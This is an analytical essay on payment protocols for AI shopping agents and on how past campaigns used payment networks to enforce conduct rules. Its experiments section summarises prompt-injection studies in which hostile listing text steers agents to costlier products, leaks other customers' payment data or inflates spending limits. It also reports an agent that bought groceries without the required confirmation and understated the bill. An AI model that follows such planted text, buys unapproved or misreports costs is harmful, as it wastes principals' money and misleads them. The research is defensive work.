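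AP2 also works for non-card payments, and its documentation includes a sample purchase through x402. The firm could attach the user's same signed limits to a stablecoin payment. But FBT Gibbons points out that the card categories, 3-D Secure and chargebacks wouldn't apply.

### Adding public conduct rules

Most of these checks enforce either the user's limits or the network's commercial terms. A public ban on gambling by agents would need a different source of authority, because users write their own mandates and can leave out any limit they dislike.

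The gambling ban is easier to express in a mandate than to make compulsory. AP2 lets anyone define a new kind of limit by giving it a name, a data format and a procedure for checking it. Verifiable Intent could be extended in a similar way. Its current limits cover what the agent buys and how it pays, and an individual's draft on the website of the IETF, the main internet standards body, proposes another family of limits and a procedure for adding more. A credential provider could make a "no gambling" limit compulsory by refusing any payment mandate without it, but payment processors and networks that check the same mandate would have to reject legitimate purchases until their software recognised the new limit. It would be simpler for the credential provider or the bank to apply the ban to every agent's payment, whatever the mandate contained.

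However, a bank that tried this on its own could break Visa's rules. Visa generally forbids issuers to block all transactions from one type of merchant or one location. The exceptions include blocks required by local regulations and temporary blocks that Visa allows in response to an immediate fraud threat. A bank therefore couldn't block agents' payments to casinos merely because it disapproved of gambling, but it could if a legislature required it.

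The checker also needs the right information. The merchant category code, which gives a seller's line of business, can identify a casino, but it can't distinguish wine from bread at a supermarket. A ban on alcohol purchases by agents that relied on the code would either allow the wine or block groceries as well. The standard fields in AP2's *Payment Mandate* don't include the code. They identify the payee by an identifier, a name and sometimes a website. A card issuer would get the code in the ordinary authorisation request, but other credential providers would need another source.

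An itemised cart would list the wine separately from the bread, but AP2 gives the cart to the seller, who profits from the sale. Giving it to the bank as well would reveal which medicines and books a customer buys, and the bank might not understand it. AP2 describes each acceptable item by a title and an identifier, often the seller's own stock code. A bank could not interpret a code such as "BAB1234", and a dishonest seller could list wine as grape juice. Enforcing rules from cart data would require a product classification that all sellers share and someone to check that they use it honestly. In a paper on agentic commerce, Visa includes structured cart data among the areas where payments still need new models.

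Enforcing some rules requires information from more than one cart. Suppose a law limited each buyer to two tickets for a concert. The cart shows how many tickets are in one order, but an agent could place ten orders, or a principal could run ten agents. The seller would have to rely on the identity systems to link all the orders to the same principal.

Even a complete and accurate cart would not show whether a rented computer was meant for break-ins. A legislature could require mandates to include a signed statement of purpose. The checker couldn't tell whether the statement was true, but the requirement might deter a firm that courts can reach, because it could not easily deny having signed the statement.

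Signed carts may help more with investigations than with blocking. If police traced a break-in to a rented machine, the seller's checkout and the firm's mandate could show who authorised the agent and what it was allowed to rent. Investigators could use the hash in the payment record to find the right order and confirm nobody had changed it. AP2 doesn't yet include an automated way to retrieve that order, and it leaves retention rules to others. The investigation could therefore fail if neither the seller nor the agent's operator had kept a copy.

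## Experiments and reported failures with agents that can pay

Signed limits protect a principal only if somebody sets them correctly and the agent buys sensibly within them. Journalists and researchers have watched agents shop, bargain and come under attack. Some agents misspent on their own, others misspent because a seller manipulated them, and in a few tests the principal caused the harm. Different controls help in each case.

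### Agents that misspend by mistake

In early 2025 the columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that worked through a web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Fowler had logged it in to grocery services with saved credit cards. According to The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then moved to Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19. Delivery, service and priority fees, a bag charge and a tip brought the bill to $31.43. Fowler learned of the purchase from a card alert, and Operator later reported the total as $19.68.

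OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before any purchase, but told The Washington Post that the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". That safeguard depended on the agent's own behaviour. Operator reached Instacart's checkout through a logged-in account with a saved card, so the order looked ordinary. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, lists the purchase as unintentional.

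A monthly budget of $500 would not have stopped this order, but a card that stayed locked until Fowler approved the exact purchase would have. The wallets behind Dots and Muse now work roughly this way, but they give no protection if the agent can also use a card saved on a shop's website. AARP, the American association for older people, reports that OpenAI's later agent mode asks permission before buying and that OpenAI trained it to refuse bank transfers. These behaviors are useful, but the agent that bought the eggs had also been trained to ask first and failed to do so.

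One order can't show how often agents do this. "Occasionally" suggests that Fowler's case wasn't unique, but OpenAI gave no rate, and newspapers rarely report purchases that go well.

Experiments show more clearly how agents treat a budget. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models bargain over real cars, electronics and property. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, and each pairing bargained over 50 products at five budgets, from 20% below the seller's cost to 20% above the retail price. The researchers told the buyer its budget and instructed it to reject any higher price, but no software enforced the limit. Some buyers agreed to prices above their budgets, and some sellers accepted less than the product had cost them.

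A wallet that refused payments above the budget would have stopped all the over-budget purchases, but not overpayment within the budget. Zhu and colleagues also saw buyers offer more than the retail price, and a buyer with a $1,200 budget could still have paid $1,100 for a product that retails at $1,000. Buyers with larger budgets settled sooner and got smaller discounts on the same products, even though they were told to get the lowest price. A principal therefore has some reason to set the limit in the wallet without telling the agent what it is, although the agent might work it out from refused payments.

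In the simulated asset market in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), the prompt warns agents of the budget rules, and the software that runs the market also checks their orders before any trade. If an agent tries to sell more than it owns, the software cancels the excess, so the agent can't break the rule even if it ignores or misreads the warning.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* came closer to ordinary trade. Agents built on its model, Claude, bought and sold employees' belongings over the company's messaging system and closed deals without asking the employees for approval. NDTV reports that 69 employees took part in December 2025, each with a $100 budget paid in gift cards. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and used one to decide who got what. The small budget made this a fairly safe test of unsupervised trading. But the experiment is weak evidence about a public market, because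 the traders were colleagues with little reason to cheat one another.

### Markets full of agents

Some problems appear only when many agents trade. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which shopping agents searched for restaurants or contractors, asked about prices and services, and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. When the search returned the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the best possible result for customers.

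The results were worse with ordinary search. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never chose the third. Businesses in such a market would gain more from replying quickly than from lowering their prices.

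Payment rules can do little about this, because each customer's agent paid a real business the agreed price. A wallet could perhaps require signed offers from three sellers before it paid, but one owner could run all three, and the savings on a small purchase might not justify the wait. A marketplace can help more, since it can hold offers for a few seconds and present them together.

Other simulations also give reasons for caution. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested agents in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both name prices. Markets of agents were worse than markets of people at reaching the price that balances supply and demand. *Market-Bench* (2026) found that a few agents won most of the rewards, but it tested only one set-up, with 20 agents and six rounds.

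Results like these depend heavily on how researchers configure the simulation. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares simulated markets with an earlier experiment on people, in which sellers knew more than buyers about what the buyers needed. Under one set of market rules, human consumers earned an average of 1.21 units per period, while simulated consumers earned from 1.61 to 6.23, depending on the version. Such simulations are good for finding problems that might occur, but their numbers are a poor forecast for a real market.

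*SoK*, the survey of attacks on agent payments, also describes a theoretical risk that rules checking one agent at a time could miss. Agents built on similar models may react to the same false news in the same way, and together they could crash a price while each stayed within its own limits. Only a control on the whole market, such as a pause in trading, would address this risk.

### Valid signatures on manipulated decisions

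An agent may treat a seller's text as instructions. Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) published an early test of this in *Whispers of Wealth*. They built a shopping agent on the first version of AP2, using the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes in every run.

The agent ranked products sensibly in ten trials with honest listings. When one product's description contained hostile text, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request. In a separate test, a malicious user obtained other customers' data in two of ten trials. With so few trials, the true leak rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 51%. The ranking result is more convincing, but it covers only one model and one shopping request.

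None of these attacks broke a signature. Suppose a cloud company lists two suitable machines, one at $40 and one at $48, and a firm asks its agent to buy the cheaper one, with a ceiling of $50. Misleading text persuades the agent that the $40 machine is unsuitable. The cloud company signs an order for the $48 machine, the agent signs its approval, and every check passes. The signatures prove that the firm authorised purchases of this kind and that nobody altered the order afterwards, but they don't show why the agent chose that machine or whether the firm would have agreed. Even a person who approved the final order might not notice the problem, because the screen would show a suitable machine priced below the ceiling.

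In September, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) measured this gap on a larger scale in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*. They used Google's unmodified sample software for AP2 version 0.2 and assumed a dishonest seller who controlled the text in its own listings.

| Effect of the attack | Trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Agent looks up another customer's payment details | 50 | 90% |
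| Agent builds an order that differs from what the seller displayed | 50 | 56% |
| Agent recommends the costlier of two suitable products | 90 | 73.3% |

All three figures come from small Gemini Flash-Lite models, the kind that AP2's sample agents use by default. The 73.3% comes from the newer of the two models. The older one, which produced the other two figures, recommended the costlier product in only 23.3% of trials.

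These rates are closer to a worst case than an average, because Louck and colleagues revised their attacks over three rounds. The success rate for looking up another customer's details rose from 32% to 60% and then 90%. A real attacker could also revise and retry cheaply, since running the benchmark's 1,440 core scenarios on eight models cost $7.35.

Larger models weren't reliably safer. Attempts to steer the agent toward a more expensive product worked on all 17 Google models tested. They succeeded 41.1% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but only 1.2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which tended to check the seller's claim, suggest a third product or decline to recommend the unfamiliar expensive brand. Developers can evidently train a model to resist, but the people who design a payment protocol don't choose which models its users run.

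Two unrelated systems for coordinating agents had the same weakness as AP2. The same kind of steering succeeded in 59 of 60 trials on them, compared with none of 60 without the misleading text. Google's consumer assistant rejected a misleading claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat, but followed the same claim in all 12 trials when the claim was on a web page it read. The assistant was only giving recommendations, so a shopper could still have caught the mistake before paying.

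Bansal and colleagues found similarly large differences between models. When GPT-4o did the shopping, hostile text often sent every payment to the attacker, while fake credentials, invented reviews and hidden instructions almost never swayed Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet in some of the tests Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time, so a model that resists manipulation may still shop carelessly.

### Which checks stop which attacks

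AP2 relies on limits set by the user to contain manipulation. The sample agent that Louck and colleagues attacked had no such limits, because it is meant for purchases that the user confirms in person. The researchers therefore checked how AP2's limits on payee and amount would have affected successful attacks on 27 models.

| What the attack changed | Successful attacks | Would AP2's limits have stopped it? |
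|---|---|---|
| Who received the payment | 634 | Yes, all of them, with a list of approved payees |
| The price, from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | Yes, all of them, with a ceiling at the displayed price |
| The product, to a costlier one | 567 | Yes, all of them, but only with a tight ceiling |
| The contents, by adding an item without raising the total | 597 | No |

This is good evidence for simple limits, which stopped whole classes of attack without having to interpret the seller's text. It also shows that a price ceiling must be close to the expected price to block a more expensive substitute. A principal who doesn't know the market price can't easily tell whether the ceiling is close enough.

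Limits also don't stop the search for another customer's payment details, because that happens before there is an order to check. The wallet company can instead refuse requests about any account other than the one that is logged in. Louck and colleagues reported the leak, and the protocol's vendor accepted it as a moderate-severity bug, but the sample software still had the problem when their paper was published.

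The proposed defence, A-VIP, builds such a restriction into the protocol. The agent can no longer name a customer, because the system identifies the account from the login session. A-VIP also records what the seller displayed and rejects an order if an item, price or payee doesn't match. In the tests, these checks blocked the credential lookups and the altered orders without blocking any legitimate purchase. They don't assess whether the seller's text is honest, so rewording an attack doesn't help the attacker. A separate scanner that did assess the text was much less effective, and wrongly flagged 12% of harmless examples in one test.

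Steering is harder to stop because the order matches the listing exactly. All 68 orders produced by successful steering passed A-VIP's checks. As a fallback, A-VIP asks the user to confirm whenever the agent picks a product that is more expensive than the cheapest suitable one. This flagged all 68 orders, but it also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a better product in which the user had named no budget. It interrupted none of the eight that named a budget, because A-VIP treats a budget as permission to spend up to that amount. A firm with a $50 ceiling would therefore apparently get no warning when its agent moved from the $40 machine to the $48 one. The fallback also misses a worse product at the same price, and it doesn't help a user who approves everything by reflex.

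Small losses of this kind can add up without exceeding a budget. With $500, the firm could rent twelve machines at $40 each or ten at $48. Its wallet would record $480 of approved spending either way, but at the higher price the firm would have two fewer machines.

An attacker can also get the spending limit raised before anyone signs it. In a demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, a user wants a camera for at most $50. Misleading information from the merchant leads the agent to ask for permission to spend up to $80 with any seller. The user accepts the explanation that checkout may need some headroom, and the merchant then charges $80 for the same camera. Every later check passes because $80 is within the signed limit. A separate $50 cap in the wallet, which the agent couldn't change, would have stopped the payment. Aviv and colleagues propose a similar check at the approval screen, which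 would reject any maximum above the user's original limit.

The camera is one of five demonstrations from their August 2026 study of AP2's second version. They catalogued 48 threats and rated eight as high-risk in at least one of five system configurations. Some of the eight have little to do with persuasion. In another demonstration, a merchant obtains payment tokens that belong to a rival's customer, because both merchants use a provider that keeps all its clients' records together. A customer's spending limit can't prevent this, so the provider has to separate the records.

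The risk ratings combine a standard severity score with a score for how much the agent's autonomy worsens the problem. They don't estimate how often an attack will happen. Eight outside raters reproduced the severity bands in 111 of 120 ratings, so the method is at least consistent. The demonstrations ran on the researchers' own test system, which had the weaknesses each one needed. They also stopped at AP2, so they didn't test whether a bank's fraud checks might have caught some of the payments.

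*SoK* surveys several agent payment protocols and describes 12 ways in which a failure in one part of the system can cause harm in another. For example, a compromised tool might change a payment after the agent has made the correct decision. Comparing the final payment with the agent's signed decision should catch this. Other losses build up over many trades that each look reasonable, so a limit on single payments will miss them. The survey found no protocol that covered every kind of threat.

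The evidence in *SoK* is uneven, however, so it is more useful as a list of things to test than as a record of losses. *SoK* calls two of the 12 routes speculative and draws its lessons from constructed scenarios as well as real incidents. One real incident is a flaw in Virtuals, a platform for launching agents, that could have affected every agent launched the same way. The survey also credits ERC-8004 with spending limits, although that standard doesn't cover payments.

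### Misuse by the principal

Most of this research assumes that the principal is honest. Louck and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and it fits their question because A-VIP is meant to protect the user. Debi and colleagues do test a malicious customer, but a login check would deal with that case too.

Aviv and colleagues also consider dishonest users. In one demonstration, a fraudster runs a shopping agent with a stolen card. The payment companies accept the agent's own assurance that the purchase is low-risk and that the cardholder has already passed an extra identity check, so they don't ask for one. Spending limits would not help, because the fraudster would set them. The researchers propose accepting such assurances only when an authorised party has signed them, as with sanctions clearances.

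Another of the 12 routes in *SoK* is splitting payments to stay below a reporting threshold. Detecting this again requires totals across all of a principal's wallets.

None of these experiments tests a conduct rule against a principal who wants to break it. For example, none measures how many rentals a wallet, an identity system or a cloud company stops when principals send agents to rent computers for break-ins. Such a test looks feasible. Researchers could mix harmful rentals with lawful ones that have identical payment data, let blocked principals try again under new identities, and record how many harmful rentals get through and how many lawful ones fail. Until someone runs such a test, the good results for payee lists and price ceilings are evidence only that these rules protect principals.

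### Failures in a working system

Laboratory attacks may also direct attention to the wrong problems. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that carried out KYC checks on applicants for a consumer credit product. The system resolved about four in five cases on the same day, whereas manual processing had taken several days. The agents didn't make payments, but payment controls depend on the checks they carried out.

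The most serious failures involved no attacker. The agents had retrieved an out-of-date policy, so they kept demanding extra proof from customers who no longer had to provide it. Staff also couldn't match the logs of the agents' actions to the decisions about particular customers. Internal audits found both problems after adversarial tests had missed them. Agents also held accounts with far more access than their tasks required, because the company's access system treated every user as an employee with a job description. These findings come from one deployment, described by the people who built it, so they can't show how common such failures are.

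Rules inside a wallet could fail in much the same way. A wallet with an outdated list of approved sellers would refuse legitimate purchases and log each refusal as correct. Testing only whether the wallet blocks bad payments would not reveal the error, so operators would also need to submit known good purchases after every rule change and count how many were refused.

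## The record of payment companies enforcing conduct rules

Nobody has tested payment controls on agents whose principals want to break a conduct rule, but banks and card networks have enforced such rules on human buyers and sellers for about twenty years. Each enforcement campaign can serve as a rough natural experiment, since researchers can compare the trade before and after the rules changed. The evidence is uneven because researchers placed hundreds of orders to study counterfeit goods, while the political cases rest mostly on the accounts of the people involved.

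### Tracing spam to its banks

The best measurements concern spam. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam sent between August and October 2010 and visited the sites that sold drugs, replica luxury goods and pirated software. They then grouped the sites by affiliate programme, the business that runs the shops, takes the payments and pays spammers a commission. Finally, they placed more than 100 orders and used payment records to identify the seller's bank for 76 of them.

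Only 13 banks handled the 76 purchases, and three of them served the programmes behind more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods. That percentage is weighted by spam volume, not sales. It also assumes that all the sites in a programme used the same bank, which the test purchases nearly always confirmed.

Spammers could cheaply replace almost everything except their merchant accounts. A new domain name cost under a dollar in bulk, and thousands of companies offered hosting. Opening a new merchant account could take weeks, and the researchers found no provider that would do it in less than five days. When the researchers placed more orders over the next four months, they found only one new bank handling the payments.

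Levchenko and colleagues proposed, but didn't test, having American card issuers refuse certain payments to a blacklist of sellers' banks. Investigators could update the list by making test purchases faster than sellers could open new accounts.

### What happened when brand owners complained

Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeits in June 2011, and a White House office helped brand owners and card networks negotiate a faster complaints procedure that doesn't need a court order. According to Krebs on Security (2012), the networks' contracts forbid merchants to sell goods that are illegal in the buyer's country. To make a complaint, a brand owner buys a counterfeit and sends the evidence to the card network, which uses the payment record to find the seller's bank. Unless the bank contests the complaint, it has to stop the sales or face rising fines.

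In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 affiliate programmes for two years, completed 429 orders and obtained records of about 170 complaints. Whenever a merchant account dropped out of use, they looked at what happened to later orders from the same programme.

| What happened next | Accounts without a complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Next order went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
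| Next order went through another bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Most sellers who received a complaint therefore found another bank, and the share that stopped taking cards altogether barely rose. The results differed by product. Among software sellers, 18% of those without a complaint had no later successful order, compared with 38% of those with one. Among drug sellers, the shares were 18% and 13%. The complaint figures cover only 16 software accounts and 32 drug accounts, so the percentages are weak evidence on their own.

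Changing banks was expensive, though. Banks that accept risky merchants commonly hold back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. A merchant selling $1 million a month could have $600,000 held back, and could lose all of it when the bank closed the account. McCoy and colleagues write that such losses often exceeded $1 million.

There is other evidence that the software campaign worked. In November 2011 a large software company, which Savage (2013) identifies as Microsoft, began complaining about every counterfeit-software programme and each new account they opened. Orders started to fail, programmes announced that they were closing, and a participant in a Russian-language forum soon wrote that all of them had closed. A Latvian bank that some sellers used also collapsed that month for unrelated reasons, so the complaints may not explain the whole decline. Two programmes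 survived by switching entirely to other brands. The company then had no grounds to complain, and the banks left their accounts open.

Drug sellers, who faced a less thorough campaign, tried to stop investigators from making test purchases. Some phoned new customers or asked them for a driving licence, a card statement or a prescription. Honest customers also disliked these checks, and one marketer reported that only about 10% of orders went through after a programme began to require photo ID. McCoy (2016) reported that companies that processed payments for counterfeiters were sharing blacklists of suspected test buyers.

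Sellers also lied about their business. In 2010, close to 90% of drug purchases carried a correct merchant category code. After Visa singled out those codes as high-risk, almost half of the purchases over eight months carried a wrong one, such as cosmetics or groceries. In the last two months, about 70% did. One software seller took payments through a Spanish car rental agency's account. Codes are most accurate when nobody loses money by reporting them correctly, so a conduct rule that relies on them will tend to make them less reliable.

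Few customers followed the sellers to other ways of paying. McCoy and colleagues report that programmes selling software tried PayPal and Bitcoin without success. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) describes a similar result for vDOS, a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. After researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal, vDOS turned to Bitcoin, but a leaked customer database showed that people who had used ordinary payment methods were unlikely to switch.

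### Cigarettes by post

An earlier campaign shows that the effect of a payment ban depends heavily on which payment methods it leaves open. In March 2005, American state attorneys general and a federal agency persuaded the big card companies and PayPal to stop handling payments for online cigarette sellers. The agreement was voluntary, but the officials could point out that many of the sellers were breaking the law by evading tax and selling to minors.

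*Effectiveness of State and Federal Government Agreements* (Ribisl, Williams and colleagues, 2011) checked hundreds of online cigarette sellers each year. The share that advertised cards or PayPal fell from 99% to 37%, while the share that took cheques or money orders rose from 36% to 78%. Average traffic to the 50 busiest sites showed no clear trend in the year before the card ban, then fell by a factor of 3.5 after it.

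This is fairly good evidence that inconvenience puts buyers off, but it probably overstates the effect. The study tracked only the sites that were busiest in January 2005, so customers who moved to new sellers disappeared from the count. Many new sellers appeared, and the total number of sellers rose from 664 to 762 in the first year before falling to 497 in the next. The study also measured visits rather than sales. In 2010 Congress closed the main gap by banning most cigarettes from the mail and requiring online sellers to check ages and pay tax.

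### The gambling act

The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 is the closest precedent for a public conduct rule on agents, because Congress made the rule and told payment companies to enforce it. Under the U.S. Code, gambling businesses may not knowingly accept payment for unlawful online bets, and payment systems must have procedures for blocking such payments. These provisions don't forbid placing a bet, and they leave other federal and state laws to determine which bets are unlawful. In 2009 an appeals court rejected the argument that this reliance on other laws made the act too vague (Yeh and Doyle, 2010, *Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act (UIGEA) and Its Implementing Regulations*).

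The largest effect came before the blocking rules existed. Americans had spent an estimated $6 billion on online gambling in 2005, according to American RadioWorks. PartyGaming, which owned the biggest poker site, announced that it would stop taking American players before the president signed the bill. The other publicly traded companies followed, as Gambling and the Law's *PartyPoker Bets $105 Million on Return to U.S* recounts. Regulators didn't finish the blocking rules until November 2008, and banks had until June 2010 to comply. The companies that left had shareholders and known executives and probably feared prosecution more than declined cards, so their departure better supports holding companies liable than building checks into the payment system.

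Some private companies, including PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker, stayed. Prosecutors alleged that the companies had disguised players' deposits as payments to hundreds of fake shops for things like jewellery and golf balls (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Charges Principals of Three Largest Internet Poker Companies*, 2011). When banks found and closed many of the accounts used for this, the companies and their processors allegedly turned to small banks in financial trouble, including one in Utah that agreed to process the payments in return for a $10 million investment. Ira Rubin, one of the processors, later pleaded guilty to deceiving banks about hundreds of millions of dollars in poker payments (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2012).

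The government shut the poker sites' American business by charging their founders, seizing five web domains and freezing about 76 bank accounts in 14 countries. Batt (2021), in *Unintended Consequences Linger 15 Years After UIGEA Enactment*, reports that offshore gambling had continued largely without interruption until then and that illegal sites were still thriving a decade later. UIGEA also exempted fantasy sports, which let DraftKings and FanDuel build customer lists that they later used for sports betting, once states could legalise it. Batt quotes a gaming lawyer who thinks the act didn't substantially reduce illegal gambling. That seems too harsh for the first months, when the largest operator left, but reasonable for the later years.

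The rules also covered some payment systems much more fully than others. Regulators gave card systems no exemption because card payments carry a merchant code. They largely exempted cheques, wires and automated bank transfers, where they saw no feasible way to track bets, but the exemption did not extend to banks that deal directly with the gambling business. They also refused to publish a list of unlawful operators, which they thought would be impractical and ineffective, so each bank had to judge its own customers.

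### Lawful bets that banks refused

The US Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 protects a company from liability when it blocks a payment it reasonably believes to be unlawful. Regulators concluded that they couldn't require payment companies to serve lawful gambling businesses. Some companies had already decided to refuse all such businesses because the profit wasn't worth the risk.

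In a comment on the draft rules, the state lotteries' association, NASPL (2007), warned that banks that blocked merchant code 7995 would also block lawful lotteries, which had to use the same code as other gambling.

Legal online gambling began in New Jersey in November 2013. By April 2014, 73% of attempted Mastercard payments and 44% of attempted Visa payments had succeeded, while American Express and Discover had approved none, a state official said in the Washington Examiner's *Firm*. Some of the Visa and Mastercard refusals may have had ordinary causes, such as a lack of funds, so these figures don't give an exact rate of over-blocking. The blanket refusals by American Express and Discover are clearer evidence of over-blocking.

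The card industry later created a separate code, 7801, for government-licensed sites. This supplied the missing information, but banks could still refuse the transactions. According to GGB News' *New Online Gambling Credit Card Code Could Help New Jersey*, New Jersey's online gambling market was worth only about $123 million in 2014, which gave most banks little reason to change their policies. The federal rule was still in effect in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Non-exclusive examples of policies and procedures*.

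### WikiLeaks and Operation Choke Point

In December 2010 PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and Bank of America stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, days after it began publishing American diplomatic cables. Unlike the restrictions on gambling, which Congress had voted on, this was not required by any statute or court. PayPal cited a State Department letter that called the publication illegal, and Senator Joe Lieberman had publicly urged companies to cut WikiLeaks off. The following month the US Treasury said it lacked the evidence to put WikiLeaks on a sanctions list.

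WikiLeaks is the only source for the claim that the blockade destroyed 95% of its revenue. Despite the blockade, WikiLeaks had published the full set of cables by September 2011. The payment companies had also blocked donations that no law prohibited. In Iceland, the firm that collected donations for WikiLeaks sued Visa's local partner for breach of contract. In 2013, more than two years after the blockade began, the country's Supreme Court ordered the partner to reopen the service.

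In Operation Choke Point, which began in 2013, the US Justice Department used subpoenas authorised by a banking statute to investigate banks and payment processors that served fraudulent merchants, including some online lenders. The controversy was about lawful businesses, because a bank regulator's guidance had listed gun dealers, payday lenders and pornography as high-risk alongside scams. The regulator withdrew the list in 2014, and the Justice Department said in 2017 that the operation was over.

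People still dispute how far officials meant to hurt lawful businesses. Internal reviews in 2015 largely cleared the Justice Department's lawyers and found that the bank regulator played little part. *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (Federal Register, 2025), the August executive order on account closures, instead describes the operation as a "systemic means" of pushing banks away from lawful industries that regulators disliked. Both accounts could be partly right, since a nervous bank may drop a whole category of customer without being ordered to.

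It is unclear whether the operation reduced fraud. A study of bank lending by Kunal Sachdeva and co-authors found that targeted banks cut off firms in the disfavoured industries, but that the firms borrowed from other banks on similar terms. Firms may have fewer alternatives for card processing than for borrowing, but the finding suggests that pressure on some banks does little if others will take the business.

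### Adult content and game stores

Card networks have more power than any single bank, and since 2020 they have used it to restrict adult content. Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub in December 2020, after a New York Times columnist reported that the site carried videos of rape and child abuse. Mastercard said its own investigation had found unlawful material on the site, but no court ordered the cut-off. Within days, Pornhub removed every video from unverified uploaders, which was most of the site. This is probably the fastest change in conduct payment companies have ever forced. Verified performers who sold lawful videos there also lost their income from card payments.

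Mastercard then wrote a general rule, in force since October 2021, that requires banks to make sure adult sites check the age and identity of everyone shown and review material before publication. In August 2021, before the rule took effect, OnlyFans, a site where many performers sell explicit material, announced that it would ban that material and blamed its banks. It reversed the decision within a week after performers protested.

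In 2025, an Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, asked payment companies to stop serving stores that sold games depicting rape and incest. In July, Steam, the largest computer game store, removed some titles and banned content that broke payment companies' standards. A smaller store, Itch.io, hid all its adult works from search, including many that nobody had complained about, while it reviewed them. It later restored the free ones to search.

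None of the companies would take responsibility for the restrictions. Mastercard said that it hadn't evaluated any game or required restrictions on lawful ones. Valve, which runs Steam, replied that processors and banks had passed on the demand and had cited a Mastercard rule against sales that might damage its brand. A developer whose game was removed had no obvious place to appeal, because each company could say another was responsible.

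### The dispute over account closures

The United States government now discourages banks from refusing customers for political reasons. On 7 August 2025, President Trump ordered bank regulators to stop using "reputation risk" in supervision where it could lead to such refusals. Under the order, banking decisions should be based on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses". Regulators had 120 days to look for banks with policies that encouraged politically motivated refusals, and can fine those that broke the law. Lenders in a federal small-business programme had to try to reinstate customers they had wrongly refused.

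The order gives no figures for how many people lost accounts, and it says it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government. The practices it targets include refusals by any "financial services provider", but its instructions go mainly to bank regulators, so its effect on the card networks' own rules is unclear.

Besides the order itself, Sidley's *President Trump Signs "Fair Banking" Executive Order* (2025) lists two Senate bills, a federal task force with Virginia and earlier steps by regulators to stop considering reputation risk. In December 2025 the regulator of national banks reported that the nine largest had restricted services to lawful industries, such as oil, guns and tobacco, between 2020 and 2023. In January 2026 Trump sued JPMorgan Chase for $5 billion for closing his accounts, a claim the bank called meritless. Banks generally reply that many closures result from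 anti-money-laundering rules, which often bar them from telling customers why.

The policy has changed with each administration. Covington's *Executive Order Raises Temperature on Debanking Issues* (2025) reports that a regulator issued a "fair access" rule in the last weeks of Trump's first term and that the Biden administration promptly put it on hold. A bank asked to enforce a new conduct rule on agents would have reason to want a statute, since following one administration's informal advice may bring an investigation under the next. The bank would also be safer suspending one principal on evidence of a break-in than refusing agents from a whole industry.

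### Why the software campaign worked

The campaigns against counterfeit software and counterfeit drugs used the same card networks and complaints procedure at about the same time. The software campaign did better, probably because one company tested every seller and complained again whenever a new account appeared. Banks learned that any account they opened for such a seller would soon draw complaints. The drug trade was larger and more profitable, and the complaints covered less of it.

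Enforcement also depended on whether sellers and buyers had alternatives. Only a modest number of banks were willing to serve counterfeiters, whose customers disliked other ways of paying. But cigarette buyers could post a cheque, and the poker companies could allegedly pay a struggling bank to help them. These cases illustrate Kraakman's condition that a gatekeeper must be able to prevent misconduct whatever alternatives the market offers.

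The software company also brought evidence that a bank could check. It knew which sellers it had licensed, and a test purchase linked a fake product to a particular account. In the gambling case, each bank had to work out which bets were lawful in which state, and many refused them all. In the WikiLeaks and game store cases, the payment companies responded to public pressure about material that no court had found unlawful. A complainant with evidence that can be checked therefore seems to help payment companies make fewer mistaken refusals as well as catch more offenders.

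### Sellers are easier targets than buyers

All these campaigns mainly targeted whoever received the money. Some rules for agents, such as a ban on gambling, would do the same, and would probably lead to the same problems with disguised payments and refused lawful bets. But a ban on renting computers for hacking targets the buyer, and the cloud company that receives the money has done nothing wrong.

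Rules are harder to enforce against buyers than against sellers. Investigators can find a counterfeiter's shop and make a test purchase because the counterfeiter has to advertise, which an agent's principal doesn't need to do. A seller that loses its merchant account may wait days for another and forfeit months of held-back revenue, while a blocked buyer may need only a new card or blockchain address. Police could set up a decoy shop to catch agents that buy stolen passwords, but a decoy cloud company would mostly attract honest customers.

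The evidence would also start with the cloud company, which can connect an attack to the payment for the machines behind it. The victim of a break-in can see the attack but usually not the payment. The cloud company would therefore have the role that the software company had as brand owner in the software campaign, but it would have to report its own paying customers, while the software company was reporting people who took its sales.

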